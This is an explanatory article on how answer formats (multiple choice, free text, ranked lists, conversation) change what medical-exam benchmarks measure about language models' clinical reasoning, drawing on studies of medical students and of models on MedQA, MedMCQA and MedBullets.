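# Multiple-choice and open-ended answers in testing language models on clinical reasoning

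## The formats in use and what a differential diagnosis is

Clinical reasoning is the process of judging, from what a patient reports, what is wrong and what to do next. Researchers have mostly tested language models on this with medical examination questions, most of which list the possible answers. A doctor meeting a patient has no such list. Testers can also present the same case without the list, or withhold most of the details until the model requests them. These formats leave different amounts of the reasoning to the model, so a good score in one does not guarantee a good score in another.

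### From a complaint to a list of causes

Examiners call a short written case with a patient's history, examination and test results a vignette. In one invented example, a 46-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after suddenly becoming short of breath that morning. She has a sharp pain on the right side of her chest whenever she breathes in. Four days earlier she got off a thirteen-hour flight. Her pulse is 112 beats a minute and her oxygen saturation is 92%, which is low. She has no fever, her lungs sound clear, and her left calf is swollen and tender.

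The leading explanation is a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot forms in a leg vein, breaks loose and blocks an artery in the lung. Sitting still for hours makes such clots more likely. Pneumonia, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and inflammation of the sac around the heart (pericarditis) can also cause breathlessness with pain on breathing in. A strained chest muscle causes similar pain. A heart attack and a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection) fit less well, though neither always causes the typical symptoms. The differential diagnosis is this set of conditions that could explain the findings, usually ordered by likelihood and danger.

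A clinician starts the list long before having all the facts. Sudden breathlessness alone suggests perhaps a dozen causes, and the clinician picks questions whose answers would reorder them. A cough with phlegm would move pneumonia up the list, while an earlier clot, recent surgery or a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen would move embolism up. Clear lungs on examination make pneumonia slightly less likely, and the swollen calf makes a clot much more likely.

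The clinician then chooses tests based on how likely each diagnosis on the list is. An electrocardiogram is used to check for a heart attack, and a chest X-ray for a collapsed lung. A D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolving clot in the blood, can rule out an embolism in a patient who was unlikely to have one. This woman is likely to have one, so a normal D-dimer result would not rule it out, and the clinician would go straight to a CT scan of the lung arteries.

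Clinicians order a differential diagnosis by the harm of missing each condition as well as by its likelihood. A muscle strain is far more probable here than a torn aorta (dissection), but a missed tear can kill within hours, while a strain can go undiagnosed for a week without serious harm. The blood thinners that treat an embolism can also make bleeding from a torn aorta deadlier. Clinicians therefore keep dissection on the list until the history, the examination or a scan makes it unlikely enough to drop.

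Exam questions skip most of the decisions a doctor makes in a typical encounter. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* describes these decisions as a sequence that runs from analysing symptoms through testing to treatment and follow-up. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond MedQA* that at a first meeting the doctor may have neither the history nor the test results, and has to ask for them without wasting effort on pointless questions and tests. The usual exam question supplies the history and test results, with irrelevant details already removed.

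### One case in five formats

The table puts the woman with the swollen calf into each of the formats that testers use.

| Format | What the test-taker sees | What the test-taker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Single best answer | The whole vignette, then "Which is the most likely diagnosis?" with A pneumonia, B pulmonary embolism, C pneumothorax, D pericarditis | One letter |
| Select all that apply | The whole vignette, then "Which of these would be dangerous to miss?" with A pulmonary embolism, B pneumothorax, C heart attack, D muscle strain, E panic attack | Every correct letter and no others, without knowing how many there are |
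| Short free text | The whole vignette, then "What is the most likely diagnosis?" | The name of a condition |
| Ranked list | The whole vignette, then "List up to five possible diagnoses, most likely first" | The candidates, their order, and a decision about where to stop |
| Conversation | "A 46-year-old woman has suddenly become short of breath"; everything else only on request | The questions, the choice of examinations and tests, a decision that enough is known, and the diagnosis |

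In a multiple-choice question, the stem is the text of the question, here the vignette and the line after it. The key is the option that the examiners count as correct (B), and the distractors are the wrong options. A single-best-answer question has exactly one key. A test-taker may reach the key by working out the embolism from the case, by seeing an option that prompts an answer they would not have produced unaided (cueing), or by ruling out the other three options (elimination). The answer sheet looks the same in each case. Blind guessing earns 25% on four options, and Xiao and colleagues note that some newer question sets offer ten to lower that figure.

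Select-all-that-apply questions are much harder to guess, because five options allow 31 different non-empty selections and only one is right. Scores on these questions also depend a good deal on the scoring rule. Suppose the correct answer is embolism, pneumothorax and heart attack, and a model picks only the first two. Exact matching gives it zero. A partial-credit rule that divides the number of options in both the model's answer and the correct answer by the number in either gives it two thirds. Bazoge (2025) applied both rules to the same answers on *MediQAl*, a collection of French medical exam questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 55% with exact matching and 80% with partial credit.

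In the short free-text format, the test-taker has to name the diagnosis without seeing any options. "Pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung" are all the same answer, so someone has to decide which wordings count as correct. Increasingly this is done by an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's free-text answer is correct. "Open-ended" ordinarily describes any question that a model answers in its own words, with no options in view. Xiao and colleagues use the term only for longer answers that could be right in many different forms, and call a disease name, a diagnostic code or a drug dose a "short answer". Even a short answer can have many possible values, since they put the number of codes in the current international classification of diseases at about 70,000.

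Of the written formats, only the ranked list has the test-taker set out a differential. Testers usually score it by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the model's first k. A model that puts pneumonia first and embolism second fails this case at k = 1 and passes it at k = 5. That score is the same whether or not the list also includes the torn aorta.

In a conversation, the model learns about the calf only if it asks about the legs or asks to examine them. Testers commonly use two language models for this format, one playing the doctor and the other playing the patient, with the patient model looking up its replies in a stored case. They can then score how the doctor model reached its diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. *KlinikeBench (2026)* has separate scores for the diagnosis, for the questions that a competent clinician must ask, and for the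 use of tools. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right 90.7% of the time and scored 89.9% on the must-ask questions, but only 44.1% on tool use.

### The main question sets

Most published scores refer to MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered its questions from real and mock medical licensing exams that were freely available online. MedQA also has Chinese-language parts, but in a table of scores the name nearly always means the 12,723 English questions, and usually just the 1,273 set aside for testing. The English questions follow the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take in three steps. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), Step 1 covers applying basic science to clinical situations, Step 2 the clinical knowledge needed to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 what a doctor needs to practise alone.

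To stay within fair-use law, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and randomly deleted one wrong option from each question. Models therefore choose from four options instead of the original five.

A typical MedQA question stem is about 117 words long, and a typical option is three or four. One sample question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday, white cells in his urine and a negative urine culture. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. They omit gonorrhoea, which would be near the top of most clinicians' lists. Another sample describes a man with weakness and wasting in one arm and overactive reflexes in a leg, and the correct answer is a mutation in a gene called SOD1. The test-taker has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and recall its genetics, but never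 has to name the disease. A MedQA score therefore measures more than diagnosis, because the questions also cover treatments, further examinations and mechanisms, and some involve no patient.

*MedMCQA (2022)* is much larger, but its questions are much less detailed. It has about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, on 2,400 topics in 21 subjects. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) report that the average question is just under 13 words long, which is too short for a vignette. Most of the questions test a single fact.

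MedBullets is closer to MedQA. It has about 300 clinical cases in the style of USMLE Steps 2 and 3, posted publicly by an exam-preparation question bank since April 2022. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, describe four-option and five-option versions of the same questions. All fourteen models they tested scored 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA.

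In the case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, an invited physician receives the record of a difficult case, reasons through the differential in front of colleagues, and commits to a diagnosis before hearing the answer, with no answer options to choose from. Researchers who want ranked lists from a model often use these cases because each has a final diagnosis to score against and an expert's differential for comparison. But editors pick the cases because they are puzzling or instructive, so they are a poor sample of ordinary clinic patients.

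### Why multiple choice took hold

Researchers use multiple-choice questions mostly because they are cheap to mark. Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher (and not the Jin of the MedQA paper), observes that a fixed set of answers lets anyone compute accuracy without hiring clinical experts. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) paid about 86 cents per thousand questions to run the most accurate model in their comparison, so the whole 1,273-question MedQA test cost them little more than a dollar. Paying physicians to read that many free-text answers would cost thousands of times as much.

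Multiple-choice marking is also more consistent. Two people with the same key will give the letter B the same mark, but they may mark a paragraph about chest pain differently. However, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that the early scoring for *Medmarks*, their suite of 30 medical benchmarks, marked some correct choices wrong because the model had ignored the answer format. Smaller models did this most, but GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for something short. Their remedy was a marking program that accepts the letter, the exact text of the option or both, and that tries to allow for negation. Two laboratories with different programs could still report different scores for identical answers, though this is a small problem compared with marking free text.

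Short questions also let an examination include every specialty, because a test-taker can answer hundreds of them in the time a few full consultations would take. Jin concedes that real life offers no answer choices, but still sees a use for MedQA as a quick screen, where a model that cannot reach the pass mark of about 60% should not go forward to clinical evaluation. That seems right, but it gives no reason to infer much from a high score.

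### Current scores

Language models now routinely score well above the pass mark. When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, the best method they tried got 36.7% of the English questions right, not far above guessing. Google's Med-PaLM later scored 67.2%. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first model to exceed the pass mark. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% in 2023.

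In MedQA runs from September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded 94.7% for both Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, against an expert reference of 87%. A month later, Freyer and colleagues recorded 96.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those two models missed 40 and 41 of the 1,273 questions, a gap so small that MedQA can no longer rank the leading models.

Models have a little more room to improve on the other sets. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, the best score on MedMCQA was 83.8%, below an expert reference of 90%. The best score on MedBullets, which has no published human score, was 89.1%.

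Liévin and colleagues list 87% as the human expert score on MedQA, beside the 60% pass mark. The figure probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (2020)*, which introduced a widely used general-knowledge test and gives about 87% as the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile of the real USMLE. If so, "expert" here means a very strong exam candidate, not a group of experienced physicians answering MedQA's own questions, and the candidates took the exam without a distractor removed.

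Freyer and colleagues also tested thirteen "decision models", a new and very cheap kind of system that chooses among the options it is given, assigns each a probability, and writes no answer of its own. Four of them scored above 87%. Through that interface, none could have proposed a pulmonary embolism for the woman with the swollen calf unless it was already listed as an option. Ordinary language models can propose one, but Nananukul and Kejriwal found that these models' accuracy also fell steeply without the options.

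## How a list of options changes the reasoning task

A test-taker who sees options printed under a vignette knows that the right answer is on a short list, which a clinician at the bedside never knows. The test-taker can guess blindly or eliminate options, and a printed option can cue the right answer (positive cueing) or occasionally a wrong one (negative cueing). Since the answer sheet shows only a letter, researchers have to infer from scores how much guessing, elimination and cueing each contribute. Most of what they know comes from medical students, whom educators have tested in both formats since at least the 1970s.

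### Guessing and elimination

Take a test-taker who, on every question, either knows the answer or has no idea at all. Write k for the share of questions they know and m for the number of options. They get every known question right, and on the remaining 1 − k they pick at random and hit the key one time in m. Their expected score p is therefore

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives an estimate of what they know from what they scored:

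k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1)

After correcting for blind guessing, the 60% pass mark on MedQA's four-option questions corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers, and the "expert" score of 87% corresponds to knowing 83%. The same correction lowers the 96.9% that Freyer and colleagues recorded for GPT-6.1 Sol by about one point, so blind guessing explains very little of the best current models' scores. Guessing helps weaker candidates more. With five options, it adds 12 points for someone who knows 40% of the answers and 2 points for someone who knows 90%.

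Few test-takers are in that all-or-nothing state. A student who has never heard of pulmonary embolism can still notice that the woman with the swollen calf has clear lungs and no fever, and cross out pneumonia. That leaves a one-in-three guess, and crossing out a second option makes it one in two. Someone who knows half the answers, and can cross out two of the three wrong options on the rest, scores 75%. The formula doesn't account for elimination, so it gives k = 67% for that score.

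Test-takers can sometimes eliminate options without using any medical knowledge. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, gives an example about a drowsy, dehydrated 20-year-old with abdominal pain and great thirst. The question asks what the blood test will show, and the options are low glucose, high glucose, normal glucose, low calcium and metabolic alkalosis (blood that is too alkaline). Glucose must be low, high or normal, so a shrewd student can drop the other two options without thinking about the patient, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in five to one in three.

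Ruling out diagnoses is a legitimate and routine part of clinical work. In a multiple-choice exam, ruling out every option but one is enough to find the correct answer. But a clinician who has ruled out pneumonia, a collapsed lung and pericarditis as causes of chest pain still has to consider a strained muscle, a heart attack and a torn aorta.

### The same beliefs, two different answers

Suppose a language model is given a case and assigns a probability of 0.40 to condition A, 0.25 to B, 0.20 to C, 0.05 to D, 0.03 to E and 0.02 to F, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other conditions. The correct diagnosis is C. If the question is open-ended, the model answers A, which is wrong.

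If the examiner prints only options C, D, E and F, the key has to be one of them, so A and B drop out, however well they fit the patient. Dividing the probability of each listed condition by their total of 0.30 (renormalising) gives C a probability of 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. The model picks C, which is correct. The last column of the table shows the result when the examiner prints A in place of F.

| Condition | Model's own estimate | With options C, D, E, F | With options A, C, D, E |
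|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | not listed | 0.59 |
| B | 0.25 | not listed | not listed |
| C (correct) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| F | 0.02 | 0.07 | not listed |

The model's differential is no better in the third column than in the second. It still gives A twice the probability of C, and with a real patient it would treat or test for A first. Its right answer shows only that it ranks C above D, E and F. A right answer to the open-ended question would have shown that it ranks C above every other condition it could have named.

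The choice of distractors therefore determines what the question tests. If A is on the list, the same model with the same beliefs fails. The MedQA question about the man with pain on urination is a real example. Gonorrhoea is not among the options, so a test-taker who thinks of it first has to choose something else, quite possibly the key. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, which could have a similar effect. If the original five options were C, A and three unlikely conditions, the deletion would remove A one time in four, and this model would then pass instead of failing.

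The two probabilities for C also rest on different assumptions. A confidence of 0.67 is reasonable if the list is guaranteed to contain the answer. There is no such guarantee in a clinic, so the right figure there is 0.20. The probabilities from Freyer and colleagues' decision models all depend on the guarantee. A ranked list avoids the problem because the model would write A, B, C, and a reader could see where C ranked.

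Real models may not follow this arithmetic exactly. But if a test-taker's beliefs stay fixed and it always names the condition it considers most likely, adding options can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, because a condition that ranks above every other also ranks above any three of them. When a model answers a question correctly in free text and incorrectly with options, either its beliefs have changed or it has not named the condition it considers most likely.

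### Cueing in both directions

Cueing changes the test-taker's view of the patient, whereas renormalising does not. In positive cueing, a student who has not thought of the right condition sees it among the options, checks it against the case and finds that it fits. In negative cueing, a distractor the student would never have thought of looks better than their own answer.

For *Thinking differently* (2021), Sam, Wilson and colleagues interviewed 21 final-year students at five UK medical schools about how they had answered eight questions with options and eight without. In one question that asked for a test, an option gave away the disease. A student described how "this lovely option of serum electrophoresis" swung them towards multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that the test helps to detect. Another student used the examiner's choice of options as evidence alongside the patient's notes, leaning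 towards gout partly because the list included no antibiotics and no procedure for an infected joint.

Students used the options in 77% of the cases where they could have. They expressed doubt about the right answer 25% of the time in free text and only 7% of the time with options. The most common reasoning method in both formats was still forming a hypothesis and testing it against the case, at 82% without options and 74% with them.

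The interviews also turned up a case of negative cueing. One question required students to recognise ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, and name the first drug to give for a mild to moderate case. Four of the eight students who answered in free text got it right, but none of the 13 who were given options did. For a score of zero on five options, the guessing formula gives a knowledge of minus 25%, which suggests that its assumptions failed here. A split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 85 tries, and the researchers had eight questions in which to find one, so the result is only suggestive.

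### What medical students score with and without options

In an early study, *A comparison of multiple-choice tests and free-response tests* (1979), Newble and two colleagues tested students and qualified doctors in both formats. In one experiment, candidates answered questions in free text and then again with options. In the other, the two formats had different questions. Scores were higher with options every time, and the gap was larger for junior and weaker candidates. Newble's group attributed the gap to cueing and wanted final exams to consist mostly of free-response questions. The larger gap for weaker candidates does little to support the cueing explanation, since blind guessing alone would produce the same pattern.

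In 1996, Schuwirth, van der Vleuten and Donkers studied cueing by testing the same content with and without options. Candidates scored modestly but consistently higher with options, which sometimes cued them towards the right answer and sometimes towards a wrong one. Reliability was almost identical (0.87 with options and 0.88 without, where 1 means results contain no random error). *Patients don't present with five choices*, a 1999 paper by Veloski and colleagues, promoted as an alternative "uncued" questions, in which candidates look up their answer in a very long list. The long list makes guessing almost useless, though candidates may still recognise an answer they could not have recalled.

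Computers have since made it practical to mark answers of a few words in bulk, and the newer studies use these "very short answer" questions. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, gave 266 students 15 questions in free text and then the same 15 with options. All 15 were easier with options. One concerned a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones in the blood. Only 42 students thought of testing for ketones, and another 165 chose that test once they saw it in the list, but a junior doctor would need to think of it without a list to treat that patient safely.

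In *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, a much larger study from 2019, Sam, Westacott and colleagues tested 1,417 volunteers from 20 UK medical schools on 50 questions, again with free text first. Scores were 21 percentage points higher with options. On the average question, 42.7% of the students who had answered wrongly in free text then picked the right option. Blind guessing among the five options would give 20%, so these students did about as well as if they had been guessing between two or three.

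Some of that improvement may come from reading the case a second time. Showing the options first does not solve the problem, because students remember them when they answer the free-text version. Sam, Field and colleagues, in *Very-short-answer questions* (2018), randomised 299 students to one order or the other and found a smaller gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores when the options came first. van Wijk, Janse and colleagues, in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (2023), repeated that design with 375 Dutch students on two courses. On one course, the gap disappeared among students who saw the options first, who scored 71.2% on the multiple-choice version and 72.3% on the free-text version.

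The fair comparison is between the first halves, before anyone had seen a question twice. In those halves, the Dutch students scored 71.2% with options and 57.0% without on one course, and 70.0% and 51.6% on the other. Among students who started with free text, the typical student got about 20% of all questions wrong at first and then right with options. That is roughly 45% of the questions they had missed, close to the British figure. About 4% went from right in free text to wrong with options. As van Wijk and colleagues admit, these figures count lucky guesses as positive cueing, and nobody has found a good way to separate the two.

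Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) ran the best designed of these studies, *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*. They took 100 questions that had already appeared in USMLE Step 2, made a copy of each without the options, and included both versions in a real internal medicine exam that counted towards students' grades. They randomly assigned the versions to students, and no student saw the same question twice. On the 71 questions that could be scored in both formats, students averaged 80% with options and 65% without.

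Mee and colleagues argue that blind guessing explains far less of that 15-point gap than a simple calculation would give. With five options per question, a group that knows 65% of the answers would reach 72% by guessing the rest, which is about half the gap. But blind guessers choose evenly among the options, so they cannot add more to the correct option's total than to that of the least popular wrong option, which only 1% of candidates chose on average. Blind guessing therefore accounts for about one of the 15 points, and partial knowledge, elimination and recognition have to explain most of the rest.

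Thirteen of the 71 questions were at least slightly easier without options. Mee and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that such questions have one very tempting distractor, and found that the most popular distractors on these 13 had not drawn significantly more candidates than those on the rest. The test was weak with so few questions, so the explanation may still be right for some of them.

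The other 29 of the original 100 questions had no clear answer without their options. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is vague without a list of five laboratory tests below it. The remaining 71 questions are convertible, meaning that they still have one definite answer without their options, but the wording of some still misled people. One asked for the next diagnostic step when the correct answer was that the patient needed no further tests. It became very hard in free text, presumably because students assumed that the examiner wanted a test. Part of any gap between the formats can therefore come from students not knowing what kind of answer to give, which has little to do with clinical ability.

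Potter and McLachlan (2025), in *Assessing medical knowledge*, compared parallel exams over three years and again found that free-text answers earned lower marks and took longer. Marks also differed between questions with basic-science and clinical stems, but the type of stem did not change the effect of format. They sensibly caution that real clinical settings also contain cues, so recognition is not purely an exam skill.

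The only attempt to pool such results provides weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, combined six groups of students from three studies and found no significant difference between formats. They then dropped the study in which students had done better in free text. In the remaining five groups, all from Potter and McLachlan's and van Wijk's exams, students scored on average 0.86 standard deviations higher with options. The investigators in the dropped study had marked the free-text answers by hand, so lenient marking could explain the higher free-text scores, but this is unproven.

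### The case for multiple choice

Many testing specialists accept all of this and still prefer multiple choice. Their best argument is that people rank in nearly the same order in both formats. Rodriguez pooled 21 studies that used the same question stems in both formats and found a correlation of 0.92 between the scores. Across 35 studies with different stems, the correlation was 0.85. If every student loses about 15 points without options, an examiner can lower the pass mark and fail roughly the same people. Mee and colleagues found that both versions of their questions predicted a student's overall exam score about equally well, and concluded that the formats measure very similar things on somewhat different scales.

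That conclusion may be a little too strong. In *Identifying academic success and underperformance*, van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2026) analysed exams that combined multiple-choice and free-text questions, and compared 902 first-year students' results with their average grades. When they put both scores into one model, the free-text score was more strongly linked to grades (standardised coefficient 0.63, against 0.36 for multiple choice). The students' other courses relied mainly on multiple choice, which if anything should have favoured the multiple-choice score. But the questions differed between the two formats, and that may explain some of the free-text score's advantage.

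The second argument is about time, since a fair exam has to cover every specialty. Lukhele and colleagues studied American university-placement exams and found that 75 minutes of multiple choice was as reliable as three hours of open-ended questions, which included essays. Short-answer questions are much closer to multiple choice in the time they take. In Mee and colleagues' exam, they took 105 seconds each, compared with 83 for questions with options. In the same total time, a test could still fit about a quarter more multiple-choice questions, enough to cancel the slightly higher reliability that short answers tend to show.

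Schuwirth and van der Vleuten hold that what a question requires candidates to think about matters more than how they answer. Scores on the same detailed cases correlate almost perfectly across formats, while scores on different material in the same format correlate poorly. A good list of options also need not give much away. For example, a student might have to choose the most urgent treatment for a woman with a nosebleed, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes, oral thrush and very few platelets. The options are HIV drugs, an antifungal, an antibiotic, a steroid and a platelet transfusion, each of which would suit some patient rather like her. To choose well, the student has to suspect HIV, work out why the platelets are low, and decide what cannot wait.

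Asking for a free-text answer does not guarantee that a question tests more than recall. When Palmer and Devitt classified the questions in a carefully prepared set of final exams, more than half of the multiple-choice questions required more than recall, compared with a quarter of the written-answer questions. Examiners who need consistent marks write questions with short, checkable answers, which are often facts.

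None of this answers one objection from Sam, Hameed and colleagues. Medical schools teach students to form a differential diagnosis, and a question with a single correct option cannot test whether they can. High correlations are compatible with this objection, since students who are good at choosing the correct option are usually good at forming a differential too. The exam would then be measuring that skill only indirectly.

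### Which of this applies to language models

The correlation argument transfers worst to language models. It concerns rank order, which is nearly all a medical school needs to decide which students to fail. People who quote a model's MedQA score usually want to know how good the model is at diagnosis, and a correlation of 0.92 doesn't help them if the score drops by 15 or 40 points without the options. The human correlation also depends on how people learn. Students learn to recognise and produce diagnoses together, from the same lectures and wards, but training on text may not develop the two abilities in the same proportion. Researchers would have to measure the correlation again across models. A mix of tiny and huge models would almost certainly give a high correlation, because the huge ones are better at both tasks, but that would be little help to a hospital choosing between two leading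 systems.

The time argument mostly doesn't apply to models, which can answer thousands of questions in either format in an afternoon without getting tired. Free-text answers still have to be marked, though, and this is more work for models than it was in the student studies. Clinicians in the 20-school study needed only 24.5 hours to mark some 71,000 answers, because software recognised the expected answers and hundreds of students had written the same few words. One model answering 1,273 different questions produces hardly any repeats.

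The point about content is the strongest. A thirteen-word MedMCQA question mostly tests recall with or without its options, so a tester who wants to measure reasoning should consider the choice of cases before the answer format. But the claim that nobody could pick the right treatment for the woman with the nosebleed without reasoning about her is based on how human readers behave. It needs to be checked for models, for instance by showing them the options without the case.

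Models are easier to compare across formats than students are, because a model that starts each question in a fresh session remembers nothing of the other version. A tester can therefore give the same model the same questions in both formats without the order effects that troubled Sam's and van Wijk's groups. Small random differences between runs remain, and they can look like cueing in either direction unless the tester repeats each question. In the student studies, scores fell by 14 to 21 points without options, which gives a rough benchmark for models. Only testing models and people on the same questions can show whether models lose more, and researchers tried to do this with a question set called FreeMedQA.

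## Comparing the same questions with and without options

Several teams have given language models the same medical questions with and without options, and their results differ widely. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FreeMedQA, reported that models scored 39 percentage points lower without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured a drop of 31 points, and *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a drop of 20. But *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that large models dropped only about 4 points, and that small models did better without options.

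Differences between the models tested can't be the whole explanation, because results also varied for the same model. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, answered MedQA questions in three of these studies. It scored 85.3% with options and 62.0% without for Nananukul and Kejriwal, 85.8% and 58.3% for Fang's team, and 85.8% and 83.9% for Cocchieri's. The multiple-choice score is easy to reproduce, but the open-ended score seems to depend heavily on how a team chooses and words its questions and marks the answers.

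### Which questions can lose their options

The comparison is fair only for questions that can be made open-ended, so Cocchieri and colleagues used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to screen questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They told it to reject a question for any of six reasons. The table lists the main reasons and adds missing pictures, which their rules did not mention.

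| Reason to reject | Example | What goes wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| Negation or exception | "Which of the following is least likely to cause these symptoms?" | Thousands of conditions are correct |
| Ranking the options | Which diagnosis to exclude first in a woman with gallstones and severe abdominal pain | The order depends on which diagnoses are on the list |
| Fine differences between options | Which statement is "most true" about a confirmatory test | Any number of statements are true |
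| Vagueness | "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is" | Nothing indicates which fact the examiner wants |
| Several right answers | "Which of the following raises the risk of pulmonary embolism?" | Surgery, cancer, pregnancy and long flights all do |
| Missing picture | What else a doctor would find in a young woman, judging by a photograph of her nails | The test-taker has to guess what the photograph shows |

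GPT-4.1 correctly rejected the gallstones question, but for a poor reason. It classified the question as a negation, apparently because of the word "excluded", but the problem is the ranking.

GPT-4.1 kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions, 895 of 1,089 from MMLU, and about 3,000 of 4,183 from MedMCQA, whose short factual questions often make no sense without the options. It rejected only 1% of the MedQA questions, which looks much too low given that Mee's group could not convert 29 in 100 USMLE questions. GPT-4.1 also let through the question about the nails.

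A safer check is to have two clinicians answer a sample of the questions without options. If they give different answers and can both defend them, the question can't be converted to an open-ended one. The tester then has to drop it from both formats so that both scores come from the same questions. Dropping these questions leaves a result that applies to diagnoses and definite facts, but much less to decisions about what to do next.

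### Rewording the question and running both versions

The tester leaves the vignette unchanged and rewrites only the final sentence. For the woman with the swollen calf, "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" becomes "What is the most likely diagnosis?" Nananukul and Kejriwal deleted the options without rewording the question, so their prompts often included "which of the following" with no options listed.

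The reworded question must make clear what kind of answer the examiner wants without helping the test-taker find it. One way to do this is to name a kind of answer only if every option was of that kind. If all four options are drugs, "Which drug should she receive?" adds no hint. If they are a drug, a scan, an operation and reassurance, "Which scan should she have?" rules out three of the four. When GPT-4.1 reworded questions for Cocchieri and colleagues, it was given the options and instructed to write questions whose answers would match one of them, so some of its rewordings may have hinted slightly at the answer.

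Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and the amount of reasoning the model may do. Each version of the question needs a new session. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* describes a simple way to do this with practice questions for the UK's medical licensing exam. The researchers entered each question without options, recorded the answer, and then entered the question with its five options in a new chat.

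The instructions are harder to match between versions. Fang and colleagues required a letter and a confidence score with no explanation in the multiple-choice version, but allowed brief reasoning in the open-ended version. Many models answer more accurately when they can write out their reasoning first, so this restriction probably lowered the multiple-choice scores. Cocchieri's team used nearly identical instructions in both versions, so their comparison is the best controlled in this respect.

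The last step is marking, where the two formats can never match completely because a free-text answer can be partly right. The doctor who marked GPT-4's answers to the UK questions had a third category, "indeterminate", for those. Most other teams use an LLM judge and allow only right or wrong, so the judge has to mark each partly right answer as one or the other.

### Testing the paired results

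The tester now has two marks for every question. Let b be the number of questions the model got right only with options, and c the number it got right only without them. If the format made no difference, b and c would be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. When b and c add up to less than about 25, it is better to treat each of these questions as a coin toss and calculate the probability directly. Questions with the same result in both formats do not enter the formula, which is why a paired comparison can detect small effects.

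The two counts are more informative than the test result. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 questions.

| Outcome | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 595 | 500 |
| Right only with options (b) | 205 | 300 |
| Right only without options (c) | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong in both formats | 195 | 100 |

Both models score 80% with options and 60% without, and McNemar's test shows that neither difference is likely to be chance (χ² is 190 for P and 100 for Q). When Model P answered a question correctly without options, it almost always answered it correctly with them too, whereas Model Q got 100 such questions wrong with options (c = 100). Model Q's losses could come from negative cueing, generous marking of the free-text answers, or inconsistency. Running one format twice shows how many answers change through inconsistency alone, and the tester can compare that number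 with c.

### Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. Each model answered 2,576 questions: the whole MedQA test, 303 from MedBullets and a sample of 1,000 from MedMCQA. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without, a loss of between 30.1 and 32.6 points after allowing for the choice of questions. The loss was smallest for GPT-5.6 Luna (23.9 points) and largest for MedGemma 4B (40.0), and it was statistically significant for every model by McNemar's test.

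The order of the models changed much less than their scores. Across the twelve models, scores with and without options had a correlation of 0.90, close to the 0.92 that Rodriguez found for people. Among the six larger models, the correlation was 0.76. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored almost the same with options (89.8% and 89.6%), but 65.9% and 60.7% without them.

The two largest losses were those of MedGemma 4B (40.0 points) and MedGemma 27B (37.6), Google models with extra medical training. Nananukul and Kejriwal take this as a sign that medically trained models rely more on the options. There are good reasons to doubt it:

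- Both models wrote far less without options. Counting prompt and reply together, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per question with options and about 180 without. The questions average 82 words, so it can have written little beyond the bare answer. Part of the difference may come from longer multiple-choice prompts, but the three models with the steepest drop in tokens, about 90%, are also the three that lost the most accuracy.
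- On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, exactly the average.
- Fang and colleagues found the opposite pattern on MedQA. Of their seven models, MedGemma 27B and a newer 4B version lost the least, at about 11 points each.
- MedGemma 4B scored 85.5% on MedQA with options here but only 65.7% for Cocchieri and colleagues. Nananukul and Kejriwal reached the MedGemma models through a different online service from the other ten. A 20-point disagreement on ordinary multiple choice makes these the least secure numbers in the study.

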